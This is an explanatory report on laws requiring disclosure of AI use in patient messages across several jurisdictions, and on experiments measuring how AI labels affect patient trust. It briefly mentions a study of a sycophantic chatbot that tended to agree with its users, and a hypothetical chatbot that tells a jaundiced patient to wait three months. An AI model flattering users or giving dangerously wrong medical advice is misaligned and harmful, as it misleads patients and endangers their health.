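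### High-risk systems and the gap for medical devices

From December 2027, hospitals will have to tell patients about some AI that works in the background. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make decisions about them. The duty applies only to the systems in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses.

Few medical uses are on that list. Annex III, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes emergency triage. The list also covers deciding who is eligible for essential public services, including health care. In examples published by the European Commission, software that invites people to breast screening is high-risk if it also assesses whether they are eligible, but generally not if it only identifies people who need preventive care.

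Most AI that diagnoses disease is instead high-risk because it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment. Those systems fall under Annex I, so the duty to inform patients doesn't apply to them. The rule will require a hospital to tell a patient that AI helped decide how long she waited in the emergency room, but not that AI read her scan, which most adults in Pew's US survey would want to know.

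Makers of AI medical devices will have to meet the act's other high-risk requirements, as well as existing device law, from August 2, 2028, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. The requirements include giving hospitals instructions that cover the system's accuracy and limits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) allows the Commission to remove duplicate requirements only where device law gives equivalent protection. Device law regulates labels and instructions for use but has no general duty to tell patients about AI.

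A separate part of Article 50 of the AI Act covers software that infers emotions from biometric data such as a patient's voice or face. A clinic whose phone agent detected distress from a caller's tone would have to tell her that it uses such software, but not why. Illinois forbids therapists to use AI to detect emotions.

### What EU privacy law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a clinic that collects personal data from a patient to tell her, at the time, why it is collecting the data and who will receive it. A doctor who uses an ambient scribe must therefore give the patient this information about the recording, even though Article 50 of the EU AI Act does not require it. The clinic can put much of the information in a privacy notice, which the patient may not read.

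The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision uses health data, a hospital generally needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The hospital must also give the patient meaningful information about the logic involved.

Having a person quickly approve an automated decision may not exempt it from these rules. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily, even though the lender had the final say. By analogy, a hospital that nearly always followed an AI score when refusing appointments might be making automated decisions. The ruling is less relevant to portal messages, because explaining a test result usually isn't a decision about the patient.

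### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Under Article 31, a business that offers a product or service using generative AI must tell users in advance that the product or service runs on AI, and must indicate that the output is AI-generated. The advance notice is also required for "high-impact" AI, a category that includes medical devices and some health care systems.

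The law protects "users," and a patient isn't always one. Patients who use a hospital's chatbot are users and should get the notice. If a doctor uses AI to draft a reply to a patient, the doctor is the user, and the software company must give her the notice. The patient is then an "affected person," someone whose life, safety or basic rights the AI significantly affects. Under the act's general principles, affected persons should be able to get a meaningful explanation of how the AI reached its result, but Article 31 doesn't entitle them to a notice.

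The advance notice can also be easy to miss. The decree that implements the act lets companies put it in a contract, a manual or the terms of use, which is not enough under the EU's guidelines. Companies that fail to give the notice can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. For unlabeled output, the government can order a correction, then fine a company that ignores the order. Before the act took effect, the science ministry announced that it would not impose fines for at least a year.

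### China

China's labeling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require two kinds of label on AI-generated content, one that people can see or hear and one in the file's metadata. Chatbot providers can put the visible label at the start, at the end, or at a suitable point in the middle of the text, or prominently on the screen around it. A national standard requires the wording to indicate that AI generated or synthesized the content.

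These rules apply to companies and other organizations that provide online AI services, so a hospital chatbot open to patients would very likely need the label. A doctor's private reply written with AI might not. An AI provider may supply text without the visible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labeling under the user agreement, and if the provider keeps a record for at least six months. Users must declare AI content when they publish it through online platforms, but a message to one patient probably doesn't count as publishing.

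Chinese health regulators' 2022 rules on online diagnosis and treatment also forbid AI software to impersonate or replace a doctor, and they ban automatically generated prescriptions. A chatbot that diagnosed a patient during an online consultation could therefore be unlawful even if it were labeled as AI. In January 2027, AB 1979 will similarly add a ban on AI performing licensed work to California's labeling rule.

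### Professional guidance in the United Kingdom and Australia

The United Kingdom relies on existing law and several sets of guidance. In its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, NHS England asks health organizations to be open with patients about the software and expects clinicians to check its notes. It also warns that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarize visits is likely to be a medical device. The guidance sets no penalty for failing to tell a patient. UK privacy law, which resembles the GDPR, separately requires organizations to explain how they use patients' data.

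The General Medical Council, which registers and disciplines UK doctors, applies its general standards to AI. Doctors must give patients the information they want or need to make decisions about their care. This would probably include telling a patient that AI recommended surgery, but it is much less clear that a patient needs to know that AI drafted a reply about a refill. A serious or persistent failure to meet the standards can lead to a warning, restrictions on practice, suspension or removal from the register.

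In 2024 the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), joined the FDA and Health Canada in publishing transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The agencies recommend giving patients relevant information in some situations, but manufacturers don't have to follow the principles.

The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra), which works with the boards that register 16 health professions, says practitioners should tell patients about their use of AI and consider any concerns they raise. How much practitioners should explain depends on the use. A doctor whose software helps interpret scans doesn't have to explain how it works, but one who uses AI to record a visit should explain the tool and what happens to the patient's information. Ahpra also tells practitioners to get informed consent before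 recording, partly because recording a private conversation without consent is a crime in some states.

This guidance explains how existing professional codes apply to AI and doesn't create a new offense. A patient can complain, and a board can caution the practitioner, impose conditions or refer a serious case to a tribunal. Boards and tribunals can use the codes as evidence of what proper conduct requires.

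### A chatbot explains a test result

Suppose a patient asks her hospital's chatbot about a slightly raised liver enzyme, and it replies that the result is common and she should repeat the test in three months. The table compares that exchange with one in which a doctor checks the same text and sends it to her.

| Place | The chatbot answers directly | A doctor checks and sends the same text |
|---|---|---|
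| European Union | The provider must ensure that she knows it is AI from the start, probably with reminders in a long conversation | No notice to the patient, though the draft may carry a mark that only software can read |
| South Korea | Advance notice that the service uses AI, and an indication that the answer is AI-generated | Probably no notice to the patient |
| China | A visible label on or near the answer | Probably no label |
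| United Kingdom | Information about how the hospital uses her data, but no specific AI notice | The doctor decides whether the patient needs to know |
| Australia | No specific notice from the chatbot, though practitioners who use it in their care should tell her | The doctor should tell her about the use of AI |

The Australian and British guidance is weakest for chatbots that answer patients without a clinician's review, which is where the EU's law is strongest. Professional regulators can discipline a doctor or nurse but have no authority over a software company, and it may be unclear which clinician is responsible for a chatbot's answers. When a clinician reviews a message, that clinician is clearly responsible for it, and in Australia is expected to be open about using AI.

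The chatbot may also count as a medical device in the EU, the UK and Australia, because it interprets one patient's result and advises her on what to do next. If so, its maker would have to show that it is safe and performs as intended, which could protect the patient if the chatbot tends to call dangerous results normal.

Neither Article 50 of the EU AI Act nor Article 31 of South Korea's AI Basic Act requires a chatbot to tell patients how to reach a person. California requires these instructions on unreviewed AI messages, and they could be more useful than the AI notice to a patient with urgent symptoms. If a patient told a chatbot that her skin had turned yellow and it advised her to wait three months, she would need to speak to a clinician that day, whether or not she knew the advice came from AI.

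## How patients react when told that AI wrote the message

People often prefer AI's replies to a clinician's when they don't know who wrote them, but they usually rate the same text a little lower when told that AI wrote it. This drop, known as the label effect, matters to legislators because it gives clinics a reason not to disclose AI use where the law allows it, as California's does for messages a clinician has reviewed. Most of the evidence comes from people reading messages about somebody else's health, so it is only a rough guide to how patients react to messages about their own.

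### Duke's test of text and label

The experiment closest to a real patient portal took place at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. In late 2023, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues invited 2,511 members of Duke's patient advisory committee to take part, and 1,455 responded (*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, 2025). Over three weeks, participants received three surveys, each with a patient's message and a reply. The messages were about a routine refill, a drug's side effect, and a scan that showed a possible cancer.

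The researchers varied the stated author independently of the real one, so some replies were labeled with the wrong author. Physicians wrote half of the replies, and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half, with minimal changes by physicians. Each reply appeared with a statement that AI had written it, a statement that the clinician had written it, or no statement.

Participants rated the AI-written text 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale, and 0.43 points higher for how cared for they felt. Naming AI as the author lowered satisfaction by 0.13 points compared with naming the clinician, and by 0.09 points compared with naming no author.

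The differences in satisfaction are small. A drop of 0.13 points is equivalent to 13 of every 100 patients lowering their rating by one point and the other 87 keeping theirs the same. About 78% of participants were satisfied with replies labeled as written by AI, compared with 82% for replies labeled as written by a human and 81% for replies with no label.

The 0.09-point difference is probably the better estimate of how much a disclosure mandate would lower patients' ratings, because clinics that don't disclose AI use usually don't say who wrote the message. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.17, so the true effect could be close to zero. But portal replies often go out under a clinician's name, so an unlabeled reply may be more like one labeled as human-written.

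The researchers expected patients to mind AI less in a message about a refill than in one about cancer. They found no such difference, though they acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect one.

### Why both results hold at once

Patients can prefer AI's writing and still dislike being told that AI wrote it, because the writing and the disclosure affect their ratings separately. The AI replies at Duke tended to be longer and more detailed, and the researchers think they seemed more empathetic. Disclosure changes what patients believe about the author without changing those qualities.

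In the Duke study, the effect of the label did not detectably depend on who had actually written the reply, so the effects of labeling and authorship can be added. Patients should therefore be slightly more satisfied with an AI reply labeled as AI than with a physician's reply labeled as a physician's. The difference would be about 0.17 points, which is the 0.30-point gain from AI authorship minus the 0.13-point loss from the AI label.

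Two other experiments also varied text and label separately. In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) had 1,454 people each rate one reply to a question from a Reddit forum where physicians answer the public. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 142 people rate answers to general health questions, written by either health professionals or GPT-4. The table shows differences in points on five-point scales. The differences for Ruben's study were calculated from its average ratings.

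| Study and measure | Gain from AI-written text | Cost of an AI label, compared with a human label | AI text labeled AI, compared with human text labeled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalier and colleagues, satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.13 | About 0.17 higher |
| Ruben and colleagues, trust | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.46 higher |
| Sun and colleagues, trust | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 lower |

The label lowered ratings in all three studies, but the benefit of AI writing varied widely. It was smallest in the study by Sun and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4 to match the length of the professionals' answers. This suggests that patients like AI replies partly because they are longer. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (2024) also found that satisfaction with clinicians' replies varied with their length, and suggested that very short replies leave people less satisfied.

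The forum study probably overstates the benefit. Its physicians were answering strangers anonymously, and Ruben and colleagues warn that they may not write that way to their own patients. The GPT-4 study may overstate the label's negative effect, because every participant saw both labels and could compare them. Its participants were also younger, with about 91% aged 18 to 34, while the median age in the Duke study was 57.

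### Adding a physician to the label

An earlier pair of experiments suggests that telling patients a physician checked an AI-written message may not prevent them from reacting worse to it. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed all participants the same four answers to medical questions, on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux. One group read that a physician had written the answers, another that AI had, and a third that a physician and AI had written them together. The first experiment had 1,050 participants from about 60 countries, and the second had 1,230 who were representative of the UK population.

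Participants rated the advice as more reliable and more empathetic when they thought it came from a physician alone. In the first experiment, reliability ratings were 0.28 standard deviations higher with the physician label than with the AI label. At that difference, a randomly chosen participant who saw the physician label would give a higher rating than one who saw the AI label about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

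The joint label did no better than the AI label. It scored 0.29 standard deviations below the physician label for reliability, and the UK experiment had the same pattern. There, the joint label described the answers as written by an AI chatbot, then revised and supplemented by a licensed doctor. This was the accurate label, because ChatGPT had drafted all the answers and a physician had edited them.

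UK participants also said they would be less willing to follow advice about a fictional patient's problem when the label named AI, either alone or with a physician. The difference was at least 0.31 standard deviations. When they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the advice, about as many did so in the AI group (18.5%) as in the physician group (19.3%), and 22.9% did so in the joint group.

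In 2024, California's legislature dropped a label that would have disclosed both the use of AI and human review. If patients react as these participants did, that label would have reduced patients' trust in clinics as much as a plain AI label would.

By contrast, *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, found 16 articles suggesting that people trust AI's decisions more when a professional validates them. Different methods may partly explain the disagreement between studies. Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) report in *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* that many patients say in surveys and interviews that they accept AI in a supporting role, while experiments comparing this arrangement with a physician working alone have had inconsistent results.

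Two experiments, with 489 and 570 people in Germany, suggest that trust in a doctor's decision depends on how the doctor uses AI. Participants imagined visiting an eye doctor. In the first experiment, they trusted the doctor's decision less when the AI had suggested a diagnosis (an average of 5.00 on a seven-point scale) than when it had only highlighted features of the image (5.37). In the second, this gap disappeared when the doctor had examined the image before looking at the AI's suggestion.

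Participants explained that a wrong suggestion could bias the doctor, which is a reasonable description of automation bias. They had less trust in doctors who saw the AI's suggestion before deciding, as clinicians do when they open a portal message with an AI draft already beside it. A label saying "Dr. Lee decided on this advice before using AI to write it up" might therefore reassure patients more than "reviewed by Dr. Lee," but it would have to be true, and most drafting tools produce the draft before the doctor has decided.

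### The wording patients prefer

Duke also asked participants to rank five possible disclosures, and 893 did so. The most popular, which 33% ranked first, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools." Cavalier and colleagues report that Duke is adopting this wording, and say it was popular because it was the shortest.

The ranking doesn't show whether participants liked that sentence because it is short or because it names the doctor first, credits her with the writing, and doesn't mention AI. If Dr. T. only glanced at a finished draft and clicked "send," the sentence would mislead patients about how much she had done. Two thirds of the participants preferred one of the other four disclosures, and nobody tested which of the five patients understood best.

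UC San Diego Health also discloses its AI drafts without using the term "AI". Its notice begins "Part of this message was generated automatically" and names the physician who reviewed and edited it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they're using AI?* This shows patients more clearly who did what than Duke's sentence does. Members of the hospital's AI committee had debated whether a notice was necessary, since clinicians use other writing shortcuts and mentioning AI might worry patients.

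California requires neither notice on a reviewed message. On an unreviewed message, where a label is most needed, AB 3030 requires the clinic to disclose generative AI specifically. The wording patients like best, "automated tools," would probably not meet that requirement.

### How much the advice itself matters

A newer experiment confirms that people prefer human advice but suggests that they also judge a message by whether it fits their expectations. In *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026) randomly assigned 1,502 US adults to be told that advice came from a licensed nurse, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT. They publicly specified their methods and hypotheses before collecting the data in July 2025.

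One scenario was about cholesterol and another was about chest pain. Some participants read advice that most people would expect, such as going to the emergency room for chest pain. Others read accurate but surprising advice, such as treating acid reflux because the details made a heart attack unlikely.

Participants rated the credibility of the nurse's advice at an average of 3.53 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.13 for the AI nurse's and 3.21 for ChatGPT's. Expected advice averaged 3.46 and surprising advice 3.12. Content therefore affected credibility about as much as the stated source did, but it mattered roughly twice as much when participants judged whether the patient should follow the advice. The researchers' broader conclusion that content outweighs source fits the judgments about following the advice better than the credibility ratings.

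The AI label had no detectable effect on how participants treated surprising advice, which they marked down by similar amounts whether it came from the nurse or from AI. This weakens the idea that a label makes people read more critically. Readers who rely on what sounds right could doubt correct advice and accept a plausible mistake.

Describing the AI as a medical specialist did not improve its ratings: participants rated the AI nurse and ChatGPT about equally. People who were skeptical of doctors tended to see the AI nurse as somewhat more competent, though the relationship was weak. An AI label may therefore slightly increase trust among some patients.

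### Labels that people don't notice

Several experiments have found that labeling a text as AI-written had no effect, partly because many readers miss the label. *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source* (König, Podszun and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 774 German adults who read a short text by ChatGPT about nutrition. Half received a sentence just below the text stating that ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence, had written it. The sentence did not change how trustworthy readers found the text or whether they intended to act on it, but only 41.5% of those who received it noticed it. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice it.

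California's disclaimer goes at the top of a message, so patients may notice it more often. The German result still suggests that other experiments may overstate a label's average effect. Landrum's team, Ruben's team and the researchers behind the UK experiment all removed participants who couldn't identify the stated source, so their results apply only to people who notice a label. If a label lowered trust by 0.28 standard deviations among the 41.5% who noticed it and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be about 0.12.

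Inattention doesn't explain every study that found no significant effect from labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Of those who saw a label saying who wrote them, 92% believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how accurate they judged the arguments to be. *Generative Artificial Intelligence With Youth Codesign to Create Vaping Awareness Advertisements* found that labels had no significant effect on young people's ratings of anti-vaping advertisements, even among those who remembered the label correctly.

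Neither subject resembles a message about the reader's own blood test. Research closer to medical advice is less reassuring for clinics. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* summarizes studies by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly offset this.

A basic AI label may also have little effect on how people respond to a chatbot. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three labels on a chatbot that tended to agree with its users. Among 2,610 participants, the basic AI label, which is all that most chatbot laws require, had no detectable effect on any rating. Warnings about the chatbot's tendency to agree lowered trust by up to 0.18 standard deviations but had limited effect on how much people followed its advice.

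### What a general notice does to the doctor

A one-time notice doesn't refer to a particular message, so any loss of trust may be in the physician rather than in a message. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 US adults fictitious advertisements for family doctors. The advertisements either didn't mention AI or described the doctor as using it for diagnosis, treatment or administrative work.

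Every mention of AI lowered the doctor's ratings for competence, trustworthiness and empathy. Even mentioning AI used only for administrative work reduced trust from 3.88 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and willingness to book an appointment from 3.61 to 3.32. The type of AI made no significant difference, and ratings fell about as much for a doctor who used it only for paperwork as for one who used it to diagnose patients. A vague notice like the one Texas permits could have the same effect, because patients would have to guess what the AI does.

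Research outside medicine suggests a possible reason. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted individuals and organizations less after learning of their AI use, because they saw it as less legitimate. The drop was smaller among people with positive views of AI.

The results from the advertisements probably overstate how much a mandatory notice would harm a practice. A doctor who advertises her use of AI seems to be emphasizing it, and participants had no reason to think that other doctors used it too. If every practice in Texas prints the same sentence on its intake form, patients can't avoid AI by choosing another doctor, and they may come to see the sentence as routine. A voluntary notice is riskier for a clinic than a mandatory one, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

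### What people choose when they know

Researchers can measure what patients think of AI by their choices as well as their ratings. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) repeatedly let participants choose whether a human or AI would respond to a distressing situation, such as arriving home to find that their father had died. The human and AI labels were truthful.

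Across four studies, none of which involved medical advice, people chose the human more often than the AI. But when they did choose AI, they rated its responses as better and felt more heard. These ratings may overstate the AI's advantage, because the people who chose it most often were probably more open to it. The first three studies used imagined situations and had 152 to 196 participants each, while the fourth used experiences from participants' own lives.

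The result still shows why high satisfaction with unlabeled AI messages isn't enough to establish that patients want them. A patient might appreciate a warm AI reply about her miscarriage and still have preferred two plain sentences from her doctor. If the message is labeled as AI, she can ask to hear from her doctor instead, if the clinic offers that option.

### Cost or correction

Reis and his coauthors describe the label effect as a bias against AI and want researchers to find ways to counteract it. Their main evidence is that every group read identical advice, so the text could not justify a lower rating. They also point out that patients' trust in their clinicians is closely linked to how patients rate the results of treatment. On this view, a label that makes patients doubt sound advice may harm them.

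Defenders of disclosure can answer that the label corrects patients' mistaken belief that a human wrote the message. In the Duke study, participants were about as satisfied with messages labeled as human-written as with unlabeled ones. Anand Chowdhury, one of the researchers, said in Healio's interview *Reassuring findings show that patients are open to AI-drafted messages* (2025) that this suggested "patients might assume a human is involved unless explicitly told otherwise." He added that this may change as people get used to AI. The study didn't ask participants what they assumed, so his explanation is an inference.

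Patients who assume a person wrote a message are unlikely to discover otherwise by reading it closely. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner, 2026) found little evidence that people could tell AI's health advice from a human's, and neither training nor experience of the illness helped. Professionals may do no better. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues, 2025), 43 Swedish mental health clinicians judged unlabeled advice and identified the author correctly 45% of the time, no better than chance.

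The Swedish clinicians also gave much higher ratings to advice they believed an expert had written. They were guessing who wrote it, so they may have been biased in favor of experts, or some may have guessed "expert" because they already liked the advice. If patients reason in this second way, they will assume their doctor wrote the most considerate AI messages.

Losing trust after learning that AI wrote a message can be a correction, depending on what the patient was trusting. If she feels cared for because she thinks her doctor spent ten minutes writing to her, when the doctor spent five seconds, a label corrects her false belief however good the text is. The 2024 experiments partly fit this explanation, since AI labels lowered ratings for empathy and reliability but not for how easy the advice was to understand.

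It is harder to judge whether patients are right to trust the accuracy of the advice less when they learn that AI wrote it. A patient usually can't check a dose herself, so she can reasonably consider who chose it. If unreviewed AI messages are wrong more often than doctors' messages, she should trust them less on average, even though some deserve full trust. Trusting them less is a mistake if they are wrong less often.

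The failure of the joint label seems to be the best evidence of bias, since a doctor's review should make AI advice more reliable, but it is not conclusive. The physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the planted errors, so patients may be roughly right to give review little credit. Still, they probably don't know about that experiment and may simply be reacting to the word "AI."

Cavalier and colleagues favor disclosure whichever interpretation is right. They argue that patients have a right to know where their information comes from, and that the drop in satisfaction is too small to justify not telling them. Ruben and her coauthors also consider disclosure ethically required, although their results suggest that it makes messages seem less empathetic. The argument about satisfaction is persuasive, but the case for disclosure would be weaker if labels led many patients to ignore correct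 treatment advice. These experiments can't establish whether labels do that.

### Accurate messages and imaginary patients

The main experiments can't show whether a label lowers trust in inaccurate messages specifically, because the researchers mostly used accurate ones. Physicians checked the AI replies in the Duke study and the 2024 experiments, a nutrition scientist checked the German texts, and even the surprising advice in Landrum's study was correct. Any loss of trust in the content will therefore look like a harm, because participants have no bad advice to reject.

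A better design would include wrong messages as well as correct ones, and show both kinds with and without a label. Suppose a label lowered the average trust rating for correct messages from 4.0 to 3.8. If it lowered the rating for wrong messages from 4.0 to 3.0, it would be helping patients tell the two apart. If the rating for wrong messages also fell to 3.8, the label would be making patients more suspicious of all messages without helping them tell which were wrong.

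Participants also had little at stake. They read a few messages about a stranger's problem or an imagined one, often from a doctor they had never met. A patient who has seen the same physician for 15 years might trust a message labeled as AI-written because of that relationship, or feel more let down by it. Single-session experiments can't show whether patients react differently after seeing the label many times.

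Many of the AI texts came from older models. GPT-3.5 wrote the replies at Duke, and Sun's team used a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Better writing might increase the benefit of AI text, but it wouldn't necessarily change the effect of labeling it as AI, which depends on what people think of AI. Landrum's results suggest that many Americans still preferred a human source in mid-2025.

Live patient portals could provide better evidence, but pilots of AI drafts have tended to measure how clinicians use them, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. UC San Diego would be a good place to compare disclosures because it already labels its AI drafts and has added a chatbot for patients to its portal (Tai-Seale, Millen and colleagues, 2026, *Early experience with a patient-facing AI chatbot integrated in a patient portal*).

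A hospital could randomly assign patients to see different truthful labels, such as "AI drafted this message and Dr. Lee edited it" or Duke's "automated tools" sentence. In California, a trial of reviewed messages could include a group with no label, though an ethics board would have to approve it. Researchers could record whether patients noticed the label, wrote back with questions, asked for a person or changed doctors.

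## Whether disclosure prevents harm

No one appears to have published an evaluation of whether AI disclosure laws have prevented injuries to patients. The case for these laws as safety measures therefore rests on experiments with labels and experience with older disclosure laws. That evidence suggests that an AI label alone prevents few injuries, mainly because it doesn't help patients tell whether a message is wrong.

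### What is known about the laws in force

California's AB 3030 has been in force for almost two years and Texas's HB 149 for eleven months. Nobody seems to have audited how many clinics comply with either law, published a count of complaints, or compared patient injuries before and after the law took effect. Nobody seems to have compared either state with one that has no such law.

Enforcement records provide little evidence on whether disclosure prevents harm. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* lists no major litigation over the law as of May 2026. Texas has pursued health AI companies mostly over their marketing. For example, Whitelock and Metrey's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers* (2025) describes an investigation of two chatbot developers for allegedly promoting their products misleadingly as mental health tools.

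The Medical Board of California may soon have data on complaints under AB 489, a separate law that bars AI from posing as a licensed clinician. Its staff planned to have a code for tracking these complaints by January 2026. The data wouldn't normally include complaints about missing AI labels. A change in the number of complaints would also be hard to attribute to AB 489, because the staff believed existing law already prohibited what AB 489 bars.

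Pew found that 46% of US adults don't know whether a provider has used AI in their care. This is indirect evidence that notices aren't reaching people, though the survey covered the whole country and most states have no general notice requirement. A survey comparing Texans with people in neighboring states would be a cheap first test of HB 149. If Texas clinics give conspicuous notices and patients remember them, a smaller share of Texans should be unsure.

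Rules that rely on people to report their own AI use can also fail because people don't report it. According to *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*, only 0.6% of submissions to *The Lancet Infectious Diseases* in February 2024 declared using ChatGPT, although more than half of about 1,600 academics in one survey had used AI in peer review. Writing a paper and reviewing one are different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure how many authors broke the rule. Clinics can partly avoid this problem by having software add the label. UC San Diego does this, but *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025) reports that hundreds of institutions have adopted the same drafting tool without clear guidelines on disclosure.

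### Whether patients notice

In the German experiment on nutrition advice, 41.5% of readers noticed a sentence saying that ChatGPT had written the text. No study appears to have tested whether patients remember a one-time notice months later, as a Texas patient would have to if her clinic told her about AI only on its intake form.

A patient who does notice a label has to trust that it is accurate. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) recorded people's brain activity as they looked at faces labeled as human or AI-generated. When the label was wrong, their responses followed the label more closely than the face's real source. Faces are very different from medical advice, but patients can't reliably identify AI text either, so they would have no way to reject a wrong label or notice a missing one.

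Labeling some messages may also make patients less careful with the others. The same paper cites research showing that people often treat content without a warning as verified and rate it as more accurate. A Californian who sees labels on some messages may conclude that a doctor wrote or carefully checked the rest. Some of the unlabeled messages will be AI drafts that a clinician approved, and physicians in Biro's experiment missed most of the errors in such drafts. Nobody has tested this effect in a patient portal.

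Readers may not suspect that AI was involved in a message unless someone tells them. Long et al. found this with polished public health messages in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. Readers of political arguments suspected AI more often. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 31% of those who saw no label thought AI had written the text, and 39% thought a human had.

### Whether a label helps patients spot wrong advice

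Most label experiments have used only accurate advice. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also included inaccurate advice in their experiments for *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*. The researchers took 150 questions from HealthTap, a site where physicians answer the public, and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, and the researchers classified 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

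In one experiment, 96 people read a mixture of physicians' answers, high-accuracy AI answers and low-accuracy AI answers without learning who wrote them. On a five-point scale, they rated the trustworthiness of the physicians' answers at 3.85, the low-accuracy AI answers at 4.06 and the high-accuracy AI answers at 4.26. They were about as willing to follow the low-accuracy AI answers (3.85) as the high-accuracy ones (4.00).

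In another experiment, the researchers told 100 people that all the answers came from a doctor, from AI, or from a doctor assisted by AI. The AI label lowered trust in the accurate AI answers compared with the doctor label, but it had no detectable effect on trust in the inaccurate ones. A label with these effects would make patients less likely to trust accurate advice without protecting them from errors.

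That result is very uncertain. Each label had only about 33 readers, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on the inaccurate answers. Some answers also counted as inaccurate because physicians had mostly rated them "maybe," and these may not have been dangerous. GPT-3 is very old, but patients may find newer models' mistakes even harder to spot because the surrounding text is better.

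People can judge an AI's text better when they have something to compare it with. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed 338 students and 563 online workers a set of hospital discharge instructions beside a version by GPT-4o. Some participants got a faithful version, and others got one with critical medical details changed in three places. Everyone knew which text was the AI's, and on average they trusted the faithful versions more.

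However, participants who said they relied heavily on AI were less sensitive to the errors, and putting key passages in bold didn't help. The researchers measured reliance but didn't assign it, so something else about these people could explain the difference. If habitual use makes people less critical, AI labels may prompt less doubt as more patients use chatbots daily. Patients also rarely have a correct version to compare with a portal message.

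More specific warnings may work better than a statement of who wrote the text. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes research in which labels saying that misleading social media posts came from AI reduced belief in the posts but had little effect on whether people intended to engage with them. Labels about potential harm were better suited to discouraging sharing. In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, a general disclaimer after a misleading article with an AI byline didn't reduce the article's influence on readers' reasoning, but a correction of its specific claims did.

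A clinic can't warn patients about specific errors, because it would fix any it knew about, but it could direct them to the details they are best able to check. For example, patients need no medical training to follow the instruction "Make sure this list matches the pills you take."

### Whether a label changes what patients do

Labels may lower people's opinion of a text without changing how much it influences them. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos et al.) measured support for four policies before and after people read an AI-written argument. The arguments raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The increase differed by 0.11 points between people who saw an AI label and people who saw no label, and the 95% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than about two points.

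Patients might respond more strongly to advice about their own health, since they have more to lose. Older participants were also about three points less persuaded by arguments labeled as AI-written than by those labeled as human-written. This could matter in health care because older patients tend to take more medicines. But *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) also concludes that labels have limited effects beyond reducing perceived accuracy.

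The evidence on medical advice is similar. Landrum and colleagues asked readers to rate, on a four-point scale, whether a fictional patient should follow the advice she received. Advice from a nurse scored 3.36, compared with 3.20 for an "AI nurse" and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Readers marked down surprising advice by 0.41 points when it concerned chest pain and by 0.16 when it concerned diet. People may therefore rely more on what sounds right when the stakes are high, whoever wrote the advice. That would be dangerous if an AI message gave a plausible but wrong explanation for a serious symptom.

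*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues for disclosure on the practical grounds that patients who know AI contributed to a scan are better able to ask informed questions, seek a second opinion and report errors. All three effects are plausible, but no study seems to have counted how often patients do these things after seeing an AI label.

### Older disclosure laws

Legislatures have required disclosure for decades in lending, medicine, food and many other areas, often with poor results. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, two law professors, argued in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails. For it to work, lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to provide it properly, and people have to read, understand and use it well. Even a good notice competes for attention with all the others a person receives. Physicians in the focus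 groups in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* also worried that required notices about AI could overwhelm patients.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also explain that legislatures keep passing these mandates because the mandates cost the government little and provoke little opposition. California's experience fits this explanation, since AB 3030 met far less resistance than AB 1979, which restricts what AI may do.

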